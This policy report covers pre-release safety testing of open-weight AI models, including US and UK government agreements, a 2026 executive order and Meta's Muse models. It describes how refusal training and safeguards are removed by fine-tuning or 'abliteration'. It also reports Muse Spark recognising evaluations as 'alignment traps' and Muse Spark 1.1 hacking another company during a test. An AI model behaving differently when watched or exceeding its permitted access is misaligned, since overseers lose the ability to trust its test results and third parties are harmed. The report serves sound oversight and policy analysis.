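# Testing open-weight AI models before release: who gives evaluators early access, and what governments learn afterwards

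## Why the timing of access matters for open-weight models

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and a computer needs only these and some fairly standard software to turn a question into an answer. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) arranges the ways of releasing a model along a scale. At one end, the developer keeps the model entirely private. Further along, people can use it through a chat application, connect their own software to it through a programming interface (an API), or fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. In all these cases the weights stay on servers that the developer controls, and the model counts as closed. It becomes open-weight when the developer makes the weights available for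 download, as Meta did with Llama 4 and DeepSeek did with R1. Most open-weight models are still not fully open source, because their developers keep the training data and training code to themselves.

People have good reasons to want the weights. A hospital or ministry can run the model on its own machines without sending data to the developer, nobody else can change or withdraw the model once a product depends on it, and some safety research requires access to the model's internals. But publishing the weights also removes most ways to correct a mistake.

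### What a developer gives up

After release, the developer of a closed model can still update its safety filters, cut off a customer, watch for patterns of misuse or shut the model down, as Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. None of this works on a copy of an open-weight model running on someone else's computer. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can remove the files, which deters casual misusers, but anyone who has already downloaded them can pass them on. Nor can the developer of an open-weight model fix a flaw for every user at once, as the developer of a closed model can. It can only publish a better version and hope that people switch.

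Safeguards meant to stop a model from helping with harm, such as refusal training, filters and monitoring, are also easy to remove or leave out once someone has the weights. Filters and monitoring are separate programs that run alongside the model, so a person running it can leave them out. Refusal training is part of the weights, but further training undoes it. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that even safeguards researchers had built to resist tampering can be removed in minutes with dozens of training examples. According to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, an attacker doesn't need to collect these examples, because the model will write them if prompted in the right way.

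The largest open-weight models take a lot of computing power and skill to run and retrain, and Tse and colleagues expect the misuse risk from them to lie mostly with well-resourced groups. But a single capable team can remove a model's safeguards and upload the modified version, so that nobody else has to repeat the work.

UK AISI, working with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found that removing harmful material from a model's training data resisted malicious fine-tuning over ten times as well as defences added after training. It does not stop a user from giving the model the missing information in a prompt. Developers have to remove the material before training begins, so if an evaluator finds a problem a week before release, the developer can only use this safeguard by training the model again.

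### Who does the testing

Two government bodies do much of the publicly known testing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced its new name and purpose. CAISI has testing agreements with several developers. Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has tracked the hacking abilities of leading models since 2023.

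The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. It is mainly a regulator, and testing is a secondary role. Third-party evaluators are non-government organizations, independent of the developer, that test models. METR and Apollo Research are two of the best known.

Some of the newer arrangements are poorly suited to open-weight models. In August 2026, the White House previewed a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release, but it covered only closed models, as Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026). Officials told companies they were considering extending it to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

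### Four moments for a test

Evaluators can get access to an open-weight model before any public release (early access), while the public can use it only through an app or API (the hosted-only period), on the day the weights are released, or later. The table lists the decisions that test results can still change at each point.

| Moment of the test | Withhold or delay the weights | Alter the model | Warn defenders | Restrict use in government |
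|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early access | Yes | Yes, given time to retrain | Yes, before the public has the model | Yes, before any agency adopts it |
| Hosted-only period | Yes, though often against an announced date | Small changes | Yes, days or weeks ahead of the weights | Yes |
| Day of weight publication | No | Only in a later version | Yes, but attackers start the same day | Yes |
| Later | No | Only in a later version | Yes, about a risk already in circulation | Yes, though agencies may have to remove it |

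Early access leaves every option open, and it lets testers try worst-case fine-tuning (training the model for harm themselves, to see how bad it could get) while the results can still stop a release. OpenAI did this kind of testing with its gpt-oss models in 2025. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai judged its GLM-5.3 model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks of further safety work, giving selected security partners access in the meantime, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing-based group Concordia AI, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. In their framework, Tse and colleagues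 add that the full weights came out only after the safety evaluations were complete. Z.ai staff co-wrote that framework, so this is partly the developer's account of its own conduct.

Withholding a model changes little if equally capable weights are already free to download. Its marginal risk, the harm its release would add beyond what existing tools make possible, is then small. On that basis, Tse and colleagues would reserve the heaviest testing for open-weight models that surpass the best closed ones. Bengio and colleagues see a weakness in this approach because a series of releases can each add a little risk and together add a lot. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes the stricter position that a model nobody can release safely should stay unreleased. In practice, the developer usually decides. Zhang observes that governments have recognised withholding as one of the strongest safeguards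 available but have not set up any clear procedure for acting on it.

While a model is available only as a hosted service, outside evaluators can sign up to use it like any other customer. UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 during such a period in July 2026, and published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before the weights were due to be released. But the service's filters can hide what the weights are able to do, and its usage limits can leave evaluators with too few runs for a firm result.

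Once the weights are public, evaluators can do everything an attacker can, without needing anyone's permission. But a thorough test takes weeks, and if it starts after release, the model is already in use during the testing.

Tests of closed models can also warn defenders, even without early access to the open-weight model. In July 2026 UK AISI, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on hacking tests, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A test of a closed model today is thus a very rough forecast of what anyone may be able to download within the year. The estimate rests on two open-weight models, covers only hacking, and does not settle whether open-weight developers will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

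Tests run after release mostly serve governments, buyers and the makers of the next version. A government can bar a model from its own offices at any time without the developer's help, so this decision depends least on timing, although removing a model that staff already rely on is harder than never adopting it. Some broader measures also remain possible. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Halting downloads also slows the spread. But if a model turns out to be dangerous after release, governments, hosting sites and defenders can only take measures like these while the model remains available.

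### Model access, information and time

Early access can give evaluators a great deal or almost nothing. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three dimensions: access to the model, information about it, and time to evaluate it.

At the lowest level of access, evaluators can't use the model before release. With black-box access, they send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Within this level, the developer can also switch off its filters for them, or give them a "helpful-only" version that never had refusal training. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word, and lets evaluators fine-tune the model on their own data. White-box access lets them see everything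 in the model, including its internal computations, and train it however they choose.

The information Charnock and colleagues describe covers the training data, how the developer will deploy the model, and the developer's own test results and safeguards. Developers may give evaluators anything from a simple assurance, such as OpenAI's statement to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, to full internal reports and transcripts.

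The time outside evaluators get with a model before release ranges from none to more than 20 business days. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they will meet their duties under the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators have often had much less. For example, those testing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues argue that in one to three weeks, testers can usually find only the obvious problems, because they have no time to build new tests or rerun the ones that broke. But longer access can delay a release, and the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that the version tested is no longer the one released.

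Better access in one respect does not fully make up for limited access in another. For example, an evaluator who can only prompt a model will find it very hard to detect a backdoor (a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour), even after reading all the documentation.

Publishing the weights gives everyone white-box access and as much time as they want, but it doesn't give them more information, since most developers do not publish their training data or internal results. An evaluator who starts after release may therefore be able to examine the model much more deeply than one who had early access, while knowing less about how the developer made it. In practice, evaluators can often run only shallow tests of an open-weight model while its release can still be stopped, and deeper tests have to wait until afterwards.

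### What three days can miss

The developer of Heron, a hypothetical model, plans to publish its weights next month but has promised to withhold them if Heron can solve half of a set of 40 hacking exercises.

An evaluator gets three days with Heron through an ordinary API. The model refuses 22 of the exercises, tries and fails at 14, and solves 4, for a score of 10 percent. That score accurately records what Heron did, and it is far below the line. But the evaluator cannot tell how many of the 22 refused exercises Heron could have solved, and has no time to check whether the 14 failures were due to Heron or to a poorly designed test.

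Suppose the evaluator has the weights and a month. On the first afternoon, the team trains Heron to stop refusing, using a few dozen examples, and it solves 9 of the 22 exercises it had refused, for a total of 13. Over the next two weeks, the team gives the model better tools, lets it keep notes during long tasks and allows it several attempts, which raises the total to 19. Finally, the team fine-tunes Heron on other hacking exercises, as a determined attacker would, and it solves 26 of the 40, or 65 percent.

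Both tests covered the same weights, which the developer intended to publish, but only the second test would have stopped the release. Some of the gap between the results was avoidable even in three days, because a helpful-only version of the model would have exposed the 9 hidden successes without anyone handing over the weights. Closing the rest of the gap took more time, and the last step also required the ability to train the model.

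Even 65 percent is a lower bound, since a better team might get a higher score. Tse and colleagues note that prompting a model and reading its answers can only give a lower bound on the worst it could do, and that tampering with the weights brings the estimate closer to the truth. A low score after a month of hard work is much better evidence of safety than one after three days, but it is still not proof.

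### Access granted, access disclosed, results published

The public record of this testing is patchy, and a gap in it doesn't prove that no test took place. Access is granted when a developer gives an evaluator the model, and disclosed when either of them says so publicly, ideally with the terms. Results are published when anyone can read what the test found. These don't always happen together. A developer may let a government test a model in secret, or may announce the test while the findings stay confidential. Evaluations done after release can produce published results even though no one granted access, because evaluators don't need the developer's permission to get the model.

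Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that they could study only publicly disclosed access, and that the access companies actually give may differ. In the United States, the public record may have shrunk. A letter that Senator Budd's office (2026) released on June 30 cited reports that CAISI had received orders to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. In August, a letter to the Commerce Department from Khanna (2026), a member of the House of Representatives, cited reports that CAISI had also removed documentation about its testing agreements with companies. Both letters relied on press reports, and CAISI did publish its Kimi K3 assessment in late July, so any ban on publication was not total. The White House's review framework is also confidential. Forlini (2026) reported that when officials went over the draft with companies in August, they had no plans to show it to anyone but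 the participants.

For these reasons, the lack of a public agreement between a developer and a government tester shows only that neither side has announced one.

A developer can delay releasing its weights or retrain its model because of a test result that nobody else sees, and a government can privately tell its own departments to avoid a model. But warning defenders requires wider disclosure, because the people who have to patch the software are spread across thousands of organisations, most of which would not learn of a finding shared only between a developer and one agency.

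## US and UK agreements for testing models before release

The US and UK governments can test AI models before release because developers have volunteered to let them. The arrangement dates from November 2023, when a group of governments and companies at a summit at Bletchley Park in England agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models.

### From Bletchley to the CAISI agreements

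The summit's statement on testing, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists ten industry participants: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The European Union and ten countries also took part, but China and Chinese companies did not. A day earlier, China had joined 27 other countries, including the US and the UK, in the Bletchley Declaration, a broader promise to manage AI risks together, as Hughes (2023) reported in *UK AI Safety Summit*.

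The participants at the Bletchley Park summit agreed that powerful models need testing before and after deployment for dangers to national security, public safety and society. In a press release, the UK government described this as a move away from relying only on companies to judge whether their own models are safe. The agreement was not legally binding, according to Information Age's *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways*. The UK also used the summit to launch its AI Safety Institute, now UK AISI, whose first task was to have tests ready for the models due in 2024.

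Under the statement, each government would be responsible for outside testing of models developed in its own country and, where it safely could, would share the results with countries where people would use the models. No participant had taken on that responsibility for models built in China. The statement does not mention open weights, although Meta and Mistral were already publishing theirs. Testing "before and after" release suits closed models, because their developers can still act on the later test.

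In August 2024, the US institute that later became CAISI announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. By the end of that year, it and its UK counterpart had jointly tested two closed models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

On May 5, 2026, CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the developers with which it has testing agreements. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), described the terms in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI can evaluate models before release, test them again after deployment and do related research. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, where evaluators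 can use secret information about weapons or cyberattacks that they could not use in an ordinary test. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match new instructions from the commerce secretary.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading unreleased models. This is good evidence that companies do hand over models. But NIST did not list the models or separate the tests done before release from those done after, so the number of early tests could be well below 40. It also gave no example of a developer delaying or changing a release because of a result. It wrote more generally that the agreements help in "driving voluntary product improvements".

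### The June 2026 executive order

A month later, President Trump created a second route to early access, focused on hacking. In April, Anthropic had previewed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds complicated software flaws and ways to exploit them. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of flaws, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). WIRED reported in *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* that officials worried attackers could use such models against critical infrastructure.

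According to Newsday, Trump called off a May 21 signing event because he disliked the order's text, telling reporters he did not want to get in the way of the US lead over China. He signed a revised order on June 2. The main change shortened the government's review from 90 days to 30, which Politico called a victory for the industry, as quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). WIRED found few other substantive changes.

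Section 3 of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out the process:

1. Within 60 days, a group of agencies builds a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests for measuring how good AI models are at hacking.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how high a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model".
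3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets that threshold.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that defenders of critical infrastructure can start work early.

The agencies have to do their part, but everything asked of the developer is voluntary.

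The 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. If a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and security firms on September 1 and to everyone on October 1, officials could get it as early as August 2, 60 days before the public. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could also comply by handing over its model two days before the partners get it. The order does not specify when the government's access should begin if a developer publishes weights without a partner stage. The natural reading is up to 30 days before publication, since partners would get the model at the same time as everyone else.

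The choice of the NSA affects what outsiders can learn. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), pointed out that the head of an intelligence agency makes the final decision on the threshold, rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The agencies must consult the commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, when they design the process, but the NSA director does not have to consult the secretary about the threshold. The order does not mention CAISI. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasted the secret benchmark with the EU AI Act, whose criteria for classifying AI systems are public. A public hacking test would show attackers what the government considers dangerous and let developers train for it, but secrecy prevents anyone outside the process from checking whether the threshold is sensible.

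The order also gives the government a say in which trusted partners get a powerful model first but sets no criteria for choosing them, as A&O Shearman noted in *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*.

Under its final clause, Section 3 cannot be read as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause covers the development, publication, release and distribution of new models, which is broad enough to include putting weights online. It limits only what officials can do under this section, so Congress could still pass a licensing law.

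### An unpublished framework and a public accord

The agencies had until August 1 to finish, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Tucker (2026) reported on August 5 in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers were attacking the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". The White House finalised the voluntary framework that month but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News.

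The order does not distinguish between open-weight and closed models, but the version of the framework previewed in August covered only closed ones. Officials were still considering extending it to open-weight models. Because the final text was unpublished, outsiders could not tell whether they had done so.

On September 29, Trump signed a separate accord at the White House with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and xAI's founder, Elon Musk. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Microsoft, which had an agreement with CAISI, did not sign, as AFP noted in *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026).

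The text runs to fewer than 400 words, most of which webindia123 reproduced in *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- It monitors the abilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems "in unintended ways".
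- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- A committee of independent board members receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The companies will also meet regularly to update their standards, and they accepted that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

None of this gives the government access to a model before release, and none of it mentions open weights, although at least five of the six companies have published some. The external auditor assesses whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", not how much harm the model could do without them. This assessment is quite informative for a closed model, because users can only use the model with its controls in place. But once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the developer's monitoring no longer applies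 to that copy, however well it performed in the audit.

Six weeks later, on November 9, nine governments (including the UK but not the US) and nine companies signed a document that does address open weights, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Dutch government. In it, developers acknowledge the risk from people removing safeguards, including by "abliteration", which finds the internal pattern behind a model's refusals and edits it out of the weights. They recognise the importance of tackling this risk while keeping the benefits of open-weight development. They also promise to support testing by qualified independent evaluators, but only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that gives nobody early access today could comply without changing anything. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive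 findings of evaluations in a standard format. This commitment is more specific, and would help fill gaps in the public record if they carry it out.

The table shows which of the main developers have joined each arrangement.

| Developer | Bletchley testing statement, 2023 | CAISI agreement announced in 2024 or May 2026 | White House accord, September 2026 | Paris Declaration, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
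| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | No |
| Any Chinese developer | No | No | No | No |

Meta and Mistral, the two companies on the list best known for open weights, have no announced agreement with CAISI. Of these arrangements, only the CAISI agreements involve named companies that have publicly agreed to let the US government test their unreleased models.

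### Would the system catch a dangerous open-weight model?

The three companies that joined in May 2026 all publish open-weight models alongside their closed ones. Google has Gemma, Microsoft has Phi, and xAI has released the weights of some older versions of Grok. NIST named no models in its announcement, so it is not publicly known whether CAISI tested any of these before release. The agreements "enable" evaluation of models that are not yet public. That wording could include open-weight models, but it does not show that a company must submit every model.

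xAI published the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024 and Grok 2.5 in August 2025, both before it had an announced agreement with CAISI. People had been able to use each model through xAI's own service for months before its weights were published. If xAI keeps to this pattern, a CAISI test of a new closed Grok model is also an early test of a future open-weight model, with plenty of time to act on the result. But the evaluators would need to know that the weights might be released later, because even testing a version with reduced safeguards does not show what worst-case fine-tuning could add.

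The Gemma and Phi families have mostly been small models meant to run on modest hardware, and they are much weaker than the best closed models. A threshold designed for models like Claude Mythos Preview would probably not cover them, and arguably it shouldn't if they add little to what attackers can already do.

Whether stronger open-weight models will cross the threshold is harder to predict, because it depends on whether the threshold moves. UK AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on hacking tests. If the NSA fixed the threshold at the level closed models reached in April 2026, and the gap stayed the same, open-weight models would cross it between August and November 2026. But the order directs agencies to "develop and maintain" the benchmark, which Cooley took to mean that it would presumably follow the frontier. If the threshold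 rises as fast as the best closed models improve, open-weight models that stay several months behind will never reach it, even when they are far more capable than the models that first worried officials.

A single threshold also doesn't account for how the developer plans to release the model. A threshold that did would be lower for open-weight models. Whether the NSA's threshold accounts for release plans is secret.

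The threshold also measures only hacking ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon would not count as a covered frontier model. CAISI's agreements cover national security risks in general, so CAISI might still test such a model if its developer had signed one.

### What happens after a bad result

Nothing in NIST's account of the agreements gives CAISI the power to stop a model's release, and the executive order doesn't either. If CAISI tested an open-weight model three weeks before its planned publication and found that, without its safeguards, the model could break into well-defended company networks, the evaluators would tell the developer. The developer could then delay the release, retrain the model, offer it only as a hosted service or publish the weights on schedule.

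The government could also help defenders prepare. Under another part of the order, the Treasury and other agencies set up a clearinghouse with industry to find and check software flaws and distribute patches. The White House also told officials to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to AI tools for defence, including covered frontier models where appropriate. An early test gives these defenders more time if the agencies pass on what they learn. The developer of a closed model can extend this head start by keeping the model with trusted partners for longer, but with an open-weight model it ends on the day of publication, when attackers get the same tool.

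Staged release can also work for open weights. Z.ai delayed releasing the GLM-5.3 weights for two weeks, following a sequence much like the one in the order, but it did so outside any of these agreements and decided for itself when the delay would end.

The order also instructs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This applies equally to open and closed models and needs no cooperation from developers. But prosecution can start only after someone has committed a crime, and US prosecutors can do little about attackers in countries that won't extradite them.

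### Does it matter that the system is voluntary?

The best argument for the voluntary system is that companies seem to want it. AFP (2026) reported that when Trump signed the June order, Google's head of public affairs, Kent Walker, called it an "important step forward", and Anthropic also welcomed it. Companies have practical reasons to take part. Government specialists know things about weapons and cyberattacks that a company's own staff can't look up, and a developer that has let them test its model can reassure nervous customers. Some companies also sell to the government, and Tucker reported that large technology companies were pitching ideas to keep getting federal contracts.

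Willing developers may also give evaluators more than reluctant ones would under a law. CAISI frequently receives models with their safeguards removed, which a company doing the minimum could easily avoid providing. Voluntary agreements can also be changed quickly, and CAISI has already renegotiated its older ones. Londono (2026) made a related case for the September accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. Londono called the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard of self-regulation, but one that leaves questions about frontier AI unanswered.

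Calling the system voluntary may also understate the pressure on companies. Ropes & Gray described the June order as a voluntary framework with "mandatory implications". Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advised developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules, and suggested that the framework could lead to heavier federal oversight. A company that refuses to take part when all its rivals do may struggle to justify that decision after an accident.

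Critics object that these agreements aren't binding. Trump called the September accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". The French lawyer Eric Barbry, speaking to AFP, asked who would punish a company that broke the accord, but added that such codes "cannot simply be brushed aside", especially as calls for regulation grow louder.

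Companies sometimes hold back models voluntarily. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). But another company under more commercial pressure might decide differently. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the consequences of hacking incidents like those the labs had recently disclosed would only grow as models improve.

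The objection is stronger for open weights, because a developer that ignores a warning and turns out to be wrong cannot take the model back. Delaying release may also hurt the developer more, because users can switch to a rival's free model in the meantime, and the Chinese developers that publish many of those models have joined none of these agreements.

Some governments want to replace voluntary testing with a legal duty, as the EU has partly done. On September 21, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, called for mandatory testing and independent review of the most advanced models, but the US, the UK, France, China and Russia did not sign, AFP reported. In the US, Trump still opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse, according to Duball. Trump has instead talked about a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, without naming any members, according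 to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In Britain, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia backed another set of voluntary principles in December, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

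## Meta: from Llama to Muse Spark Open

Meta has published the weights of its models for years, but it has never announced an agreement that lets a government test them before release. Most of what outsiders know about how the models are tested comes from Meta's own reports and from evaluators it chose.

### What Meta tested in the Llama models

Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and called it the first "frontier-level" open-source model. Its technical report on the Llama 3 family described a trial in which pairs of people spent six hours planning a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Some pairs had only the internet, while others could also use Llama. Meta found that the pairs with Llama had no significant advantage. A similar trial on hacking, with 62 volunteers from Meta's own staff, had the same result.

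The Center for AI Policy's *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024) gave Meta credit for testing voluntarily but objected that it had "run a closed-source safety test on an open-source AI system". The group, which campaigned for a licensing law for advanced AI, could find evidence of tests only on the version with its safety training in place. Researchers had already removed the safeguards from Llama 2 for about $200.

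The group worked from a public report, so it couldn't rule out tests that Meta had left out of it. But its point about method is good, because a trial of a model that refuses requests partly measures the refusals.

Meta disclosed less about Llama 4, which it released in April 2025. The model card, a short document published with the weights, described targeted tests on chemical and biological weapons and on cyberattacks, but gave no scores for them. Meta concluded that the models did not plausibly enable catastrophic cyberattacks. *Life After Llama* recounts that critics also questioned Llama 4's results on ordinary benchmarks, alleging that the answers had leaked into its training data.

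There is no public sign that a government institute had early access to either model. Llama 3.1 came out a month before the US institute announced its first agreements with developers, and Meta still had no such agreement in June 2026.

### Muse Spark starts out closed

After Llama 4, Meta reorganised its AI work. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer. The new group's first model, Muse Spark, came out on April 8, 2026, but Meta did not release the weights. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Anyone testing Muse Spark therefore had reason to think that a similar model might later be available to download.

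Meta published the evidence behind the launch twenty days later, in the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. The company had tested the model under its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which covers chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. A model reaches the "high risk" threshold if it could substantially contribute to one of the framework's catastrophe scenarios. Meta can still release it if safeguards reduce the remaining risk to "moderate or lower".

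Meta judged that Muse Spark, without safeguards, was likely at the high-risk level for chemical and biological weapons. It could not rule out that the model would help someone carry out an attack. To reduce the risk, it trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and set up systems to detect and deter persistent misuse and to monitor suspicious users over the long term. Meta also said it had filtered the model's pretraining data. It rated the hacking and loss-of-control risks as moderate or lower.

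Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for deception, had early access to a version saved shortly before launch. It found that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness, or recognising that it is being tested, of any model Apollo had observed. In its written reasoning, Muse Spark often called Apollo's tests "alignment traps" and gave the fact that someone was testing it as a reason to be honest. This makes good behaviour in the tests weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

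Meta then checked 20 evaluations for signs that this awareness had changed the model's behavior. It found such signs in three, none related to dangerous capabilities or to the launch decision. Most of the problem involved outside tests whose materials were public, so the model may have seen them in training. On Meta's own tests of dangerous capabilities, the model almost never wrote that it was being tested.

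That is fairly reassuring, but a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Meta acknowledged that a sufficiently sophisticated model could make an entire evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone cannot rule this out. White-box access would let researchers look for signs of it inside the model.

Before the public could use Muse Spark, another outside group found ways around its refusals, and Meta fixed most of these workarounds in its Meta AI app. This shows how early testing can lead to changes, but Meta made the fixes in a service it controls.

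### Irregular's hacking tests

Irregular, a company that tests AI models against realistic security problems, evaluated Muse Spark's hacking abilities with two private sets of tests. One consists of individual tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or avoiding detection by security software. The other, CyScenarioBench, requires a model to combine many steps into a complete attack. According to Irregular's *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model solved four of the six hardest individual tasks at least once. It completed none of the full attacks, usually because it could not apply what it found at one stage to the next.

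Three months later, Muse Spark 1.1 did better. Irregular's *Assessing Muse Spark 1.1 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports success rates of at least 75 percent on the individual tasks and one complete attack. Irregular thought the new model would noticeably help highly skilled hackers but be less useful to beginners. In both assessments, Irregular concluded that the model it tested did not materially change the threat from cyberattacks. Neither article gives test dates, so it is unclear whether Irregular finished the tests before Meta released the models.

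Meta was more cautious about the new version. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated July 9, the company said it could no longer rule out that the model, without safeguards, was at the high-risk level for hacking. The model solved 92.9 percent of Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, on the first attempt, up from 65.4 percent. The two verdicts are compatible, since Meta's threshold is based on what a model could contribute to a catastrophe, while Irregular judged how much the model changed the overall threat. A developer deciding whether to publish weights has more reason to use Meta's more cautious standard.

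During one of Irregular's tests with Meta, a configuration mistake left Muse Spark 1.1 connected to the internet, and the model hacked into another company. Meta disclosed the incident on August 5, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026).

### Did Meta sign with CAISI?

While Meta was preparing version 1.1, US officials were pressing it by email to submit its models for voluntary government review, according to Reuters' June 23 report *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026), which cited The New York Times. Meta was by then the only major US developer without a review agreement. It told Reuters that it was "working through the details" and hoped to sign one soon.

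As of early December, neither Meta nor CAISI appears to have announced a signed agreement, so no date or terms are public. Meta could still have signed one without announcing it. The government made its request confidentially, and the public learned of it only because four people talked to a newspaper.

If Meta did sign, its terms might resemble those NIST described in May for Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Almost four months passed between Meta's statement to Reuters and the release of its largest Muse weights. That was enough time for a serious evaluation, but it is unknown whether CAISI did one.

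### The release of Muse Spark Open

Meta began with a smaller Muse model, releasing the weights of the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer on August 10. Hugging Face (2026) explained that Glimmer is distilled from Muse, meaning that Meta used a larger model to train it. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets people use and modify it with very few conditions.

Muse Spark Open followed on October 15. It has 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) recommends it for coding and long autonomous tasks. The licence is more restrictive than Glimmer's, with some commercial terms, but many developers can use the model for free.

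A model of this size would usually need a data centre, but Meta says this one runs on two Apple desktop computers, which together have about a terabyte of memory. At the common two bytes per parameter, the weights would take up about 1.6 terabytes, so they have to be compressed to fit. A small group can therefore run the model without renting servers from a company that might notice misuse. Retraining it takes much more hardware, but a group could rent that briefly and then run the result at home.

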